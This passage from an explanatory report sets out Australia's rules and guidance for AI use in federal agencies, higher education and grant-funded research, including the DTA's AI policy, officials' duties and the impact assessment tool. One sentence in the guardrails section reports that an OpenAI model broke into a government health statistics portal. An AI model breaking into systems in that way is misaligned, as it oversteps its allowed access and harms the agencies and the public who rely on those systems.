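# Australia's rules and guidance for responsible AI use in government, universities and research

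## What are these rules, and whom do they bind?

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its rules for AI in federal government, higher education and publicly funded research come from several bodies with different powers, and range from Acts of Parliament to non-binding advice. Federal departments and agencies follow the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the AI policy), which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) writes and administers. Universities and private colleges answer to the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), the national higher education regulator, which has handled AI mainly through advice. Researchers who apply for federal grants, and the experts who assess their applications, follow the rules of two funders, the Australian Research Council (ARC) and the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC).

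Older law underlies all of these rules and applies whatever tool a person uses. In its response to a Senate inquiry on AI, the Australian Government (2026) listed the main branches, including privacy, administrative, workplace, consumer and anti-discrimination law. A department that sorts benefit claims with a machine-learning model must still decide each claim lawfully, and agencies must read the AI policy alongside such laws.

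The DTA uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers chatbots and the predictive analytics that agencies were running long before chatbots appeared. Governance had not kept up with this earlier use. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, a federal parliamentary committee, noted an audit finding that 36 federal entities had reported adopting emerging technology such as AI by 2022–23, mostly without a policy or governance framework for it.

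### Who issues what

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) describes itself as the government's "adviser" on digital strategies, policies and standards. Its AI policy is an instruction from the executive to its own agencies, and Parliament has not enacted it. On the policy's implementation page, the Australian Government (2025) states that all non-corporate Commonwealth entities "must apply this policy". The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 defines these as the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, such as the Australian Taxation Office. Corporate Commonwealth entities, such as the science agency CSIRO, have their own legal personality and are only encouraged to follow the policy.

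The policy does not apply to Defence or the national intelligence community, though they may adopt parts of it voluntarily. This exemption includes the intelligence functions of the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs. The policy also does not cover state agencies or private companies.

Version 1.1 of the policy, which took effect on 1 September 2024, had two mandatory requirements, according to the iTnews article *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. Each agency had to make someone accountable for carrying out the policy and publish a statement on its approach to AI. Version 2.0 replaced version 1.1 on 15 December 2025 and added duties on strategy and on assessing individual uses.

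TEQSA's authority, by contrast, comes from statute. It registers higher education providers, which must meet the Threshold Standards, a set of legally binding minimum requirements, to gain and keep registration. The standards are general, and TEQSA's publications on AI advise providers on how to keep meeting them when students have access to capable AI tools. Most universities are established under state Acts, so the DTA's policy does not apply to them.

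The Australian Research Council (ARC) explains that the NHMRC funds biomedical and medical research, while the ARC funds the other disciplines, from the natural sciences to the humanities. Both released updated policies on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request) on 28 April 2026. According to NHMRC (2026), the policies keep human judgement at the centre of grant selection. The funders can enforce them because they control grant money and access to the grant process. Under the ARC's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (2026), the council will discard an assessment if it suspects that the assessor used generative AI inappropriately, and it may act against an assessor if an investigation finds a breach of the national research integrity code. The policies do not cover work that neither body funds, though the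 integrity code may.

As a federal agency, the ARC complies with the DTA's policy in its own work, as its *AI Transparency* statement sets out. As a funder, it writes separate rules for those outside the agency, and it has committed to updating them in line with the principles of the DTA's policy. This commitment is one of the few formal links between the rules for government and those for research.

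The table below sorts the main instruments by legal force.

| Force | Instrument | Issued or administered by | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Privacy Act 1988 and other general laws | Parliament; various regulators | Everyone each Act covers, including federal agencies |
| Binding standard | Threshold Standards | TEQSA | All registered higher education providers |
| Binding administrative policy | AI policy, version 2.0 | DTA | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, except Defence and the intelligence community |
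| Funding condition | Generative AI policies of April 2026 | ARC and NHMRC | Grant applicants, their institutions and assessors |
| Voluntary guidance | AI Ethics Principles; national assurance framework; TEQSA's advice on AI | Industry department; federal, state and territory ministers; TEQSA | Nobody directly |

Officials have based binding requirements on voluntary texts, so the bottom row matters more than its position suggests. The clearest example is the set of principles the government published in 2019.

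### The AI Ethics Principles

The principles began with a discussion paper, CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The industry department took public submissions on it until the end of May that year. The OECD adopted its own AI principles the same month, and Australia adheres to those too. The final Australian list appeared on 7 November 2019. The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets out the eight principles as follows.

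1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing. AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment. Organisations should identify and justify a system's objectives, and even for an internal efficiency tool they should account for effects on people outside.
2. Human-centred values. Systems should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy. This excludes deception, unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance, but it allows interference with certain rights where that is reasonable, necessary and proportionate.
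3. Fairness. Systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly. The organisation responsible should consult the people whom a system may affect.
4. Privacy protection and security. Organisations should govern the data that a system uses and also the data it generates, look for vulnerabilities and prepare for deliberate attacks.
5. Reliability and safety. A system should do what its makers intended throughout its life, which calls for continued monitoring and testing.
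6. Transparency and explainability. People should be able to understand when AI is significantly affecting them. They should also be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system, however small the effect.
7. Contestability. Where a system significantly affects a person, group or environment, there should be a timely way to challenge its use or its outcome.
8. Accountability. The people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and should answer for its outcomes, with human oversight.

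Most of these principles are hard to object to but, taken alone, hard to apply. Under the seventh, for example, the right to a challenge depends on a "significant impact", and the department leaves that threshold to context. The principles never had legal force. On its page, the department now describes them in the past tense and directs industry to the Guidance for AI Adoption of October 2025, which has six practices.

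The principles have become more important inside government. On 2 December 2025, the DTA released an AI impact assessment tool. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) explains that teams use it to identify, assess and manage the risks of a particular use of AI against the eight principles. The AI policy requires an impact assessment for certain uses, and agencies can meet that requirement by completing the tool. A team that completes it must assess in writing how principles such as fairness and contestability apply to its own system, which the 2019 text could not require. Two of the principles also correspond to duties in the policy itself, which requires agencies to publish a transparency statement and name an accountable person for each use the policy covers.

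### The national assurance framework of 2024

The DTA's policy covers only the federal government, but states and territories run most schools, hospitals and police forces. In June 2023, federal, state and territory ministers for data and digital matters agreed to work towards a consistent approach. A working group co-chaired by the federal and New South Wales governments started from the assurance framework that New South Wales had made mandatory for its agencies in 2022 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024). Ministers released the result on 21 June 2024.

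Assurance here means producing evidence that a system works as expected and that its use is lawful and safe. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) has two parts. One is a set of practices under each of the eight Ethics Principles, such as complying with anti-discrimination obligations. The other consists of five "cornerstones", the arrangements that an organisation needs before the practices can work:

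- Governance: existing lines of responsibility should extend to AI, and the business or policy area should lead, with technologists in support.
- Data governance: agencies should keep data that are accurate and representative, because a model's output depends on them.
- A risk-based approach: agencies should judge each use separately and look again when a system moves from one phase of its life to the next, for example from testing to deployment. High-risk settings may call for a review body.
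- Standards: agencies should align with recognised AI standards where practical.
- Procurement: contracts should secure access to relevant information and proof of performance testing, and should avoid tying the agency to one vendor.

The framework also covers cases where people disagree about whether a product is AI. Staff should consider assurance when the team identifies AI in a project, a vendor advertises it, or users or the public believe it is there.

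All of this is worded as "should". Each government writes its own rules to suit its laws and circumstances, and the ministers created no body to check that those rules match. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office, in *Prompt action* (2024), described the framework to state agencies as a "governance template", which seems about right. Its value is that it gives governments a common vocabulary. The DTA committed to developing and piloting a federal assurance framework.

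### The guardrails proposal and the National AI Plan

While officials wrote these rules for government, ministers were preparing obligations for the whole economy. A September 2024 paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The national framework had already described this work as covering testing, transparency and accountability for organisations that design, develop or deploy such systems.

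The government expected those obligations to arrive when it issued its first AI policy. The Australian Government (2024) described version 1.1 as sitting "alongside whole-of-economy measures such as mandatory guardrails". It also said consultation had shown that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, repeated the point about guardrails in the ministerial announcement of the policy, Katy Gallagher's *New policy for the use of AI in government* (2024).

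The Australian Government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 instead relies on existing legal frameworks. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, calls these frameworks "robust" and says established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI. Each regulator is still responsible for harms in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.8 million over four years, tests advanced models and advises ministers and regulators but has no regulatory powers. The law firm MinterEllison told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that the government would not introduce a standalone AI Act or mandate the guardrails.

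Observers disagreed about how much the government's approach had changed. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called it a "major reversal". The law firm Maddocks saw a cautious, incremental approach consistent with earlier guidance, including parts of the guardrails paper. The government's statements support the scholars' view. In 2024 it told the public that the existing system was unfit for the distinct risks of AI, and fifteen months later it made that system the basis of its approach, though it kept the option of targeted new laws if gaps appeared.

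The change removed a support that federal agencies had expected. No general AI statute requires a company to test a system before selling it to a department, or to disclose how the system performs. The department has to secure both by contract, so the procurement cornerstone may matter more than was intended.

In 2026 ministers returned to legislation, mostly for AI companies. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced standards for large data centres and AI training, which they expect to legislate in early 2027. On 10 November the prime minister promised mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, as The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). His promise followed the disclosure that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The government is developing a separate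 legal framework for agencies' own automated decision-making, in response to the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme.

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

The ARC's first rule on generative AI, which Research Professional News reported in 2023, banned assessors from using it. The rule came more than a year before the DTA's policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2019 | The industry department publishes the eight AI Ethics Principles |
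| 2022 | New South Wales makes an AI assurance framework mandatory for its agencies |
| July 2023 | The ARC bans grant assessors from using generative AI |
| 21 June 2024 | Federal, state and territory ministers release the national assurance framework |
| 1 September 2024 | Version 1.1 of the AI policy takes effect |
| September 2024 | The government proposes ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI |
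| 12 November 2025 | The government releases an AI plan for the federal public service |
| 2 December 2025 | The National AI Plan relies on existing law; the DTA publishes version 2.0 of the AI policy |
| 15 December 2025 | Version 2.0 takes effect |
| 28 April 2026 | New ARC and NHMRC policies on generative AI begin; the ARC now allows assessors limited use |
| 15 July 2026 | The government sets up an Office of AI and announces standards for data centres and AI training |
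| 10 November 2026 | The prime minister announces mandatory safeguards and a regulator for AI companies |
| 10 December 2026 | Under the Privacy Act, regulated entities must begin to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions |
| 15 December 2026 | The main 12-month deadlines in version 2.0 of the AI policy fall due |

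## What must a government agency do?

Version 2.0 of the AI policy keeps the two duties of version 1.1, on transparency statements and accountable officials, and adds six more. The first new requirement starts on 15 June 2026 and the rest start in December 2026, according to a January announcement by the Digital Transformation Agency (2026). Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to assess AI they were already using.

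Several duties apply to an "AI use case", which is a specific application of an AI system to achieve an objective or perform a task. A use case is in scope if it meets any of the policy's criteria, one of which is that failure or misuse of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm.

| What the agency does | Force | Due | Under version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency statement and review it yearly | Must | Already in force | Must, from 28 February 2025 |
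| Name accountable officials | Must | Already in force | Must |
| Develop a strategic position on AI adoption | Must | 15 June 2026 | No duty |
| Establish an approach to responsible use, including incident handling | Must | 15 December 2026 | No duty |
| Introduce mandatory AI training for all staff | Must | 15 December 2026 | No duty |
| Name an owner for each in-scope use case | Must | 15 December 2026 | No duty |
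| Create a register of in-scope use cases and share it with the DTA every six months | Must | 15 December 2026 | No duty |
| Assess the impact of in-scope use cases | Must | 15 December 2026; 30 April 2027 for existing use cases | No duty |
| Apply the AI technical standard | Strongly recommended | No date | Not in the policy |
| Refer to the AI procurement guidance | Strongly recommended | No date | Not in the policy |

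These dates are deadlines, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) asks agencies to act sooner where practicable. It also suggests interim processes.

### The public statement and the strategic position

The transparency statement is the only one of these documents that an agency must publish. It describes the agency's general approach to AI. The agency must review it every year, or sooner if that approach changes significantly, and must tell the DTA about each change.

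The strategic position is mainly for staff. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* says the position must "emphasise how AI opportunities can be identified and embraced" and give staff clear direction. An agency can write a separate AI strategy, add to an existing one or produce other material. This duty to promote AI was the first new duty to fall due, and most of the new safeguards followed six months later. The order fits the policy's stated aim of "accelerated and sustainable adoption", but it also let an agency tell its staff to embrace AI before it had a process for handling AI incidents.

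Some agencies have reported their progress in their transparency statements. The APS AI Tracker website logs changes to those statements and uses AI models to summarise them. APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission* records that the aged care regulator promised in early 2026 to add its strategic position to its statement by 15 June. By late September, the regulator reported in its statement that it had developed the position as part of a digital and data strategy for 2026–2029. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* shows a large department at an earlier stage. Its January 2026 statement included a table of the policy's requirements, most of them marked "in development", with due dates running to December. Agencies write these statements themselves, so the statements show what an agency has promised or set up on paper but little about how well those measures work.

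### Accountable officials and use case owners

An accountable official is responsible for carrying out the policy across the agency. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, which supported version 1.1 of the policy, stated that the policy did not make these officials responsible for the agency's AI use cases. Under version 1.1, an agency could therefore comply without naming anyone responsible for a particular system.

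Version 2.0 closes this gap with a second role, the accountable use case owner. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* sets out both roles, and agencies must follow it.

Accountable officials have five main duties:

- answer for the agency's implementation of the policy;
- notify the DTA of new high-risk use cases;
- act as the agency's contact point and respond to the DTA's requests for information;
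- take part in whole-of-government AI forums, or send a delegate;
- keep up with changes to the requirements.

The duty to notify applies when an agency decides to deploy a use case with a high inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards), reassesses an existing use case as high-risk, or decides that one is no longer high-risk. The notice should describe the type of AI, its intended application, how the agency reached the risk rating and any sensitivities. According to the standard, notification is meant to give the DTA a view across government and help it develop ways to reduce risk. It is not a request for permission and is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

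Agencies have wide freedom in choosing the official. They can appoint one person or the chair of a committee, or split the duties among several executives. The Department of Finance has a committee co-chaired by two accountable officials, while the Australian National Audit Office has shared the role between its chief operating officer and chief information officer. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, welcomed the arrangement because it places responsibility with senior leaders. ACS (2025) told its members that this would ensure AI adoption "is not left solely to technical teams". The standard does not guarantee this, because it suggests that officials may come from business or policy areas but also lists the chief information officer and chief technology officer as suitable examples.

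A use case owner registers the use case with the accountable official, conducts the impact assessment, monitors the system and revalidates the assessment when required. High-risk use cases require further actions. Owners must know the AI Ethics Principles, the policy and the impact assessment tool, and must be able to identify risks or have access to people who can. Agencies can divide ownership, for example between a business area and a technology area, and owners can delegate their tasks. Sharing the work is sensible for a complex system, but it could also dilute responsibility.

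### The internal register

The register links the two roles. For each in-scope use case it must contain at least 13 items, which fall into four groups:

- identification: the name of the use case, a reference number, a description of what the AI does and why, and the owner's name and email address;
- technology: the type of AI, the stage of its life and how far the agency has applied the technical standard;
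- classification: the domain of government work, the pattern of use and the criteria that brought the use case into scope;
- risk: the inherent rating, the residual rating (the risk that remains after safeguards) and the date of the latest impact assessment.

For use cases with a high inherent risk, the agency must add the dates of the last review and the next one.

General-purpose tools are awkward to register because one product may serve hundreds of purposes. The DTA offers two options for a tool such as Microsoft Copilot. An agency can treat the whole product as one complex use case and act on the highest level of risk among its uses, or it can treat each use separately, giving each an owner and, if the use is in scope, an entry in the register. The first option involves less paperwork but applies the strictest treatment to everything staff do with the tool.

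Agencies must share the register with the DTA every six months, starting when they create it. The policy gives the public no right to see the register, though an agency may publish its own. The transparency statement doesn't have to list individual use cases, so the most detailed record of how the federal government uses AI will be visible mainly to officials.

### Responsible use and incidents

By 15 December 2026 an agency must also have an approach to responsible AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* sets five minimum elements:

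1. a process for adopting AI use cases that fits the policy and the agency's own risk management;
2. a way to inform staff who design or implement AI about the Ethics Principles;
3. a route for staff to report safety concerns, including incidents;
4. routes for the public to report safety concerns, "appropriate to the agency's AI use";
5. clear processes for dealing with incidents, in line with how the agency manages other technology incidents.

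A governance body or senior executive must oversee the response to an incident. Beyond that, the accountable official decides what suits the agency. A small agency that uses little AI could amend its existing documents and assign someone to advise staff as questions arise, while an agency that uses AI heavily could write dedicated policies and procedures.

Much depends on what counts as an incident. The policy's definitions, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* and the appendices that follow it, adapt a draft from the OECD. An incident is an event in which an agency's development or use of AI, or a malfunction, directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

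- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or harm from breaches of legal obligations such as privacy and intellectual property;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition requires harm to have occurred. If a caseworker notices that a model has wrongly flagged a hundred families and stops the letters before they go out, the event may not qualify. Staff could still report it as a safety concern, and an agency may widen its own definition. Near misses are a major source of safety lessons in aviation and medicine, so agencies would do well to include them.

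Agencies also handle incidents largely internally. Neither these operational requirements nor the Standard for accountability obliges them to report incidents to the DTA. The DTA will know about a high-risk use case before anything goes wrong, but it may not hear when a use case the agency rated as low-risk fails.

### Staff training

Every agency must require all staff, including those who do not work with AI, to take training on responsible AI use. The DTA supplies a module on AI fundamentals, which agencies can use as it stands, modify or build into existing courses. Agencies should give further training to staff with particular roles, such as those who buy, develop or deploy AI systems.

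Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 of almost 200,000 public servants had completed the foundation training by early July 2026. Close to half the workforce still had to complete it, with five months left. The policy gives agencies some room because it requires them to "implement" mandatory training by the deadline but doesn't set a completion rate. Completion rates also provide little evidence of whether a short general course changes what people do with the tools.

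### The technical standard and the procurement guidance

The DTA released its AI technical standard on 31 July 2025. *Govt use of AI now guided by technical standard* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the standard applies to systems that agencies build themselves and to those they buy, including pre-trained models and managed services. The standard divides a system's life into the same three phases as the internal register, which are Discover, Operate and Retire. Its technical requirements run from initial design through deployment and monitoring to decommissioning. An agency that follows the standard therefore has to plan for checking a system after launch and for shutting it down.

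The standard turns general principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability into technical practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government's use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it separates "required" items from recommended ones. The word "required" can mislead, because the AI policy only "strongly recommends" that agencies apply the standard. An agency must meet the required items only if it chooses to conform to the standard.

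In Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*, Lucy Poole of the DTA said the standard "isn't about adding more processes" and should fit into the governance and delivery frameworks that agencies already have. The register adds some pressure to adopt the standard. For each in-scope use case, the agency must record whether it has applied the standard fully, partially or not at all, and the DTA will see the answers twice a year. These records should show the DTA where agencies ignore the standard and whether it needs to become mandatory.

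Agencies also do not have to consult the procurement guidance, which helps them manage AI risks when they buy products and services. This is a weakness because a department depends on its contract to learn how a vendor's system performs, and the guidance covers what to ask for. Other measures partly compensate for this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* to the AI plan for the public service included a requirement that suppliers on two government-wide panels, for management advice and for labour, disclose any planned use of AI in their work. It also scheduled new AI clauses for standard Commonwealth contracts in early 2026.

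Below these recommendations is a weaker category of things that agencies "should consider", such as the DTA's guidance on public generative AI tools.

### Exemptions and voluntary adoption

The policy's exemption covers the whole defence portfolio and all the work of seven intelligence bodies:

- the Office of National Intelligence;
- the Australian Signals Directorate;
- the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service;
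- the Australian Secret Intelligence Service;
- the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation;
- the Defence Intelligence Organisation;
- the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission.

AUSTRAC (the financial intelligence agency), the Australian Federal Police and Home Affairs are exempt only in their intelligence roles. Home Affairs must therefore follow the policy in its other work. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* records that the work covered by the department's statement includes the SmartGate system at airports and predictive models for cargo. Outsiders may find it hard to tell where such work ends and intelligence begins.

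Exempt bodies may opt in to parts of the policy only if doing so does not compromise national security. According to ASIO's published account of how it governs AI, a senior delegate makes the decisions with advice from staff across the organisation.

Corporate Commonwealth entities can also choose to adopt all, some or none of the requirements. APS AI Tracker's *Food Standards Australia New Zealand* describes one that opted in. The food regulator's November 2026 statement described a use case register, named owners for higher-risk uses and an annual review, all adopted voluntarily. According to the DTA, 21 agencies outside the mandate had published transparency statements by July.

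### Chief AI Officers

In November 2025, between the two versions of the policy, the government released its AI plan for the Australian Public Service (APS), the federal civil service. The plan created a second senior role, the Chief AI Officer. Every non-corporate Commonwealth entity had to appoint one of its senior executives to the role by 30 June 2026.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *People* chapter of the plan says Chief AI Officers lead change in their agencies, while accountable officials look after the governance needed to comply with the AI policy. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, compares the two roles to an accelerator and a brake. The Chief AI Officer looks for opportunities, promotes adoption and challenges habits that slow it, but works within risk boundaries that the accountable official sets. The Chief AI Officer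 needs seniority and influence but does not have to be a technical expert.

Almost every agency met the deadline, many of them shortly before it. Appointments rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 two weeks later, including some by corporate entities, according to Finance figures reported by Information Age. Of the 106 entities required to make an appointment, only two had not done so by 1 July, and one of those was created that day. The government only encouraged the 74 corporate entities to take part, and 18 of them had confirmed a nomination.

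The late rush supports a criticism in Social Cyber's *AI "Accountable Officials" In the APS* (2025) that Chief AI Officers would have little chance to shape the strategies they were meant to deliver. Agencies had to settle their strategic position on AI by 15 June, two weeks before they needed a Chief AI Officer. On 15 June, at least 50 of the 106 agencies had no Chief AI Officer.

The two mandates also cover different bodies. The Department of Finance's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* lists ASIO, the Australian Signals Directorate and the Department of Defence among the agencies that have appointed a Chief AI Officer, who promotes AI as part of a government-wide scheme. The AI policy does not require any of the three to have an accountable official to guard against AI's risks.

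#### Can one person do both jobs?

Finance prefers that two people hold the roles but allows one person to hold both, particularly in small agencies. iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) reported that the Australian Federal Police and the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), planned to give both roles to one executive, though neither is a small agency. IP Australia, which administers patents and trade marks, did the same with its deputy director general. It argued that two appointments would create "a dichotomy" between driving AI adoption and answering for its risks.

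IP Australia's argument has merit, because an executive who must answer for failures has a reason to be careful about what to promote and cannot blame a colleague for the result. But the same executive also decides how to use limited time and attention, and the government is pressing agencies to show results from AI. An executive with an adoption target in mind can easily defer the slow, careful review they should insist on.

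The table of trade-offs in Finance's pack warns that an accountable official who becomes Chief AI Officer may be too risk-averse and stifle innovation. It does not list the opposite risk, that enthusiasm for AI could weaken compliance. Elsewhere the pack acknowledges the tension of being "both advocate and guardian" and recommends that agencies state explicitly how they will manage it.

Appointing a different person to each role does not fully solve the problem either. At the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the chief information officer was the accountable official and the Chief AI Officer reported to him. iTnews pointed out that the person meant to challenge his decisions was therefore his subordinate. This is probably safer than the reverse, because the official responsible for limiting risk outranks the one promoting adoption, but both work in the technology division and may share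 its blind spots.

The concern about combining the roles is based on incentives, and neither iTnews nor Social Cyber names a case in which an officer holding both let a harmful system through. An agency's other checks may matter more than its number of officers. At ASIC, an AI board approves use cases. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* shows that by March 2026, nine months before the deadline, the regulator reported having a register, named owners and an impact assessment process. An agency that combines the roles without a board like ASIC's has much less protection.

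### Changes since version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the policy is still current in early December 2026, but the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has revised the supporting material. In May, the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* told agencies to classify their AI use according to an "Attachment A", and the policy's appendices ran only from A to C. By November, a rewritten standard referred agencies to an Appendix D of the policy. *Appendix D*, published on its own page, sets out seven patterns of use, such as coding and image processing, and six domains, such as service delivery.

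The rewritten standard also changed what a transparency statement must contain and gave newly established agencies three months to comply. The DTA made these changes to binding duties without giving the policy a new version number, so an agency that checks only whether version 2.0 still applies could miss them. The classification also affects the internal register, where agencies must record a pattern and a domain for each use case. Agencies that built their registers early may need to reclassify their entries.

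The APS AI Plan also called for a larger amendment to the policy and the impact assessment tool, to accommodate a new committee that would review high-risk use cases. The committee was planned to be fully operational in late 2026 or early 2027.

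## Which uses of AI are covered, and how is their risk assessed?

Most duties in the AI policy apply only if a system counts as AI and the agency's particular use of it is in scope. The policy uses the OECD definition, which depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. A spam filter is AI because it works out from past examples which features mark junk mail, without a programmer writing down the exact criteria. On the usual reading, a payroll program is not AI because a person specified in advance every step it uses to turn inputs into outputs.

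The Digital Transformation Agency expects agencies to keep up with changes to this definition, which it plans to review as regulation of the wider economy matures.

### Which uses are in scope

An agency must check every new use of AI against a list of criteria while it is still designing the system, and must document the result. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to begin these checks by 15 December 2026. A use is in scope if it meets any one of the five criteria in the policy's Appendix C:

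1. Using the AI, misusing it or its failure could cause more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations, the environment, or rights that a cultural group holds collectively, such as those of First Nations peoples.
2. The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these.
3. The public may interact directly with the AI, or the AI or its outputs may significantly affect the public, without human review.
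4. The AI's design involves personal or sensitive data, as the Privacy Act defines them, or security classified information.
5. The DTA directs that the use carries elevated risk.

The first criterion is easy to meet and covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunction. The fourth doesn't depend on harm. A model that sorts staff leave requests is in scope because it uses personal data, even if its mistakes have only minor consequences. The wording is less clear for a general chatbot that wasn't designed to handle personal data, since staff may still paste it in. The fifth criterion lets the DTA bring in a use that an agency has left out, one of the few places where the DTA can override an agency's judgement.

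Agencies should also take particular care in seven areas: employment decisions such as recruitment, automation of discretionary decisions, justice and democratic processes, law enforcement and border control (including profiling), health, education, and critical infrastructure. A use in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk, but an impact assessment is more likely to find risks there.

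The policy does not cover incidental uses such as grammar checkers and internet searches with AI features. An agency that adopts an out-of-scope use must still obey privacy and security rules, and must check the use against the criteria again if it changes materially.

Early experiments are exempt from the policy if they don't commit the agency to going ahead or to design decisions that would affect a later system, don't risk harming anyone, and don't create or worsen privacy or security risks. If the agency is likely to proceed, it should apply the policy while the experiment is still running. This timing is sensible because it is hard to assess a system before the team knows what it will be. But the team itself judges when proceeding has become likely, and an enthusiastic team may apply the policy late.

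An agency can register a general-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot as one use case or several, and this choice also affects the risk assessment. Suppose staff use Copilot to tidy up meeting notes and to summarise complaints about named people, and the second use is rated medium-risk. If the agency registers both as one use case, it must take the actions for medium risk across both. If it registers them separately, it may find that the note-taking needs no impact assessment, but it then has to know how its staff use the tool.

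### How the assessment tool works

Every in-scope use needs an impact assessment. *About the AI impact assessment tool* describes the 12-section tool that the Digital Transformation Agency supplies for this, and reports that 21 volunteer agencies tested an earlier draft between September and November 2024. An agency may use its own process if it includes all the tool's provisions and produces the same or higher risk ratings. Either way, the team must start the assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply any agreed safeguards before deployment.

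An assessing officer completes the form and an approving officer signs off the ratings. The assessing officer may be a technical or risk specialist, or a project officer from the business area that wants to use the AI. The use case owner may fill one of the two roles. The Digital Transformation Agency expects assessing officers to seek peer review and expert input as required, but for a simple use they may need little help from outside the team. A team can therefore supply most of the evidence about its own project's safety, and although it knows the work best, it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable assessment.

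#### Sections 1 to 4: the threshold assessment

Section 1 records who is responsible, what type of AI the agency will use, which scope criteria apply and which experts the team consulted. It also includes a legal check, which teams complete only if they have classified the use as decision-making and administrative action. An agency generally needs express legislative authority to use AI to automate an administrative decision under an Act, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *1. Basic information* recommends getting legal advice.

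In section 2 the team describes the problem without mentioning AI, then the purpose of the AI, and then the non-AI alternatives. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) points out that these alternatives may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. The team also identifies the people the system may affect and explains the expected benefits, with measures it can check after deployment. Starting with the problem is one of the tool's better features, because a team that starts with a product can easily define the problem as the lack of that product.

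Section 3 is the risk rating. The team rates eight risks:

- reduced access to government services, or less inclusive services;
- unfair discrimination;
- stereotyping or demeaning portrayals;
- harm to people, businesses or the environment;
- loss of privacy;
- security problems that arise from the data;
- security problems that arise from the AI system itself;
- damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence.

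For each risk, the team judges how likely it is and how serious the consequence would be, then reads the rating from a matrix. The table below shows the matrix from the pilot version of the tool, the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*. It has five levels of consequence and five of likelihood, which range from rare to almost certain.

| Consequence | Rating is low if the risk is | Rating is medium if the risk is | Rating is high if the risk is |
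|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Rare, unlikely or possible | Likely or almost certain | (never high) |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain | (never high) |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely, possible or likely | Almost certain |
| Major | (never low) | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain |
| Severe | (never low) | Rare | Unlikely, possible, likely or almost certain |

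Only six of the 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence give a low rating. A severe consequence is never rated low, even when it is rare. The overall rating is the highest of the individual ratings, so one high rating makes the whole use high-risk, even if the other seven are low. When people are unsure or disagree, they should choose the higher rating.

The DTA changed two things after the pilot. In the pilot, teams rated risks after taking account of the safeguards they had or planned. They now rate inherent risk, which assumes only the standard controls already in place, so a team can no longer avoid the full assessment by promising safeguards it has not yet built. The DTA also dropped one of the pilot's nine risks, the AI's influence on decisions that affect people. This weakens the tool slightly, because influence on administrative decisions still brings a use into scope, but teams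 have to rate it under another heading, such as harm or discrimination.

The consequence levels come from a table of examples in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to the guidance. Under privacy, a minor consequence is an isolated exposure of limited sensitive data about a small group, while a major one is serious misuse of private data that affects a large segment of the population. In most rows, the consequence level rises with the number of people affected. The table therefore gives little help in rating a grave harm to very few people, such as a wrong decision that leaves one person without income for months. A careful team could still rate such a harm as major, because the examples are only illustrative.

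A different problem with the reputation row is that teams must partly predict how politicians will react. At the severe level, the minister loses confidence in the agency, and both government and opposition see a "catastrophic failure of management".

Section 4 records the outcome. If every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend stopping there, and the approving officer decides whether to agree. If any risk is medium or high, the team must complete the full assessment, change the scope or function of the system until all risks are low, or abandon the project.

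#### Sections 5 to 12: the full assessment

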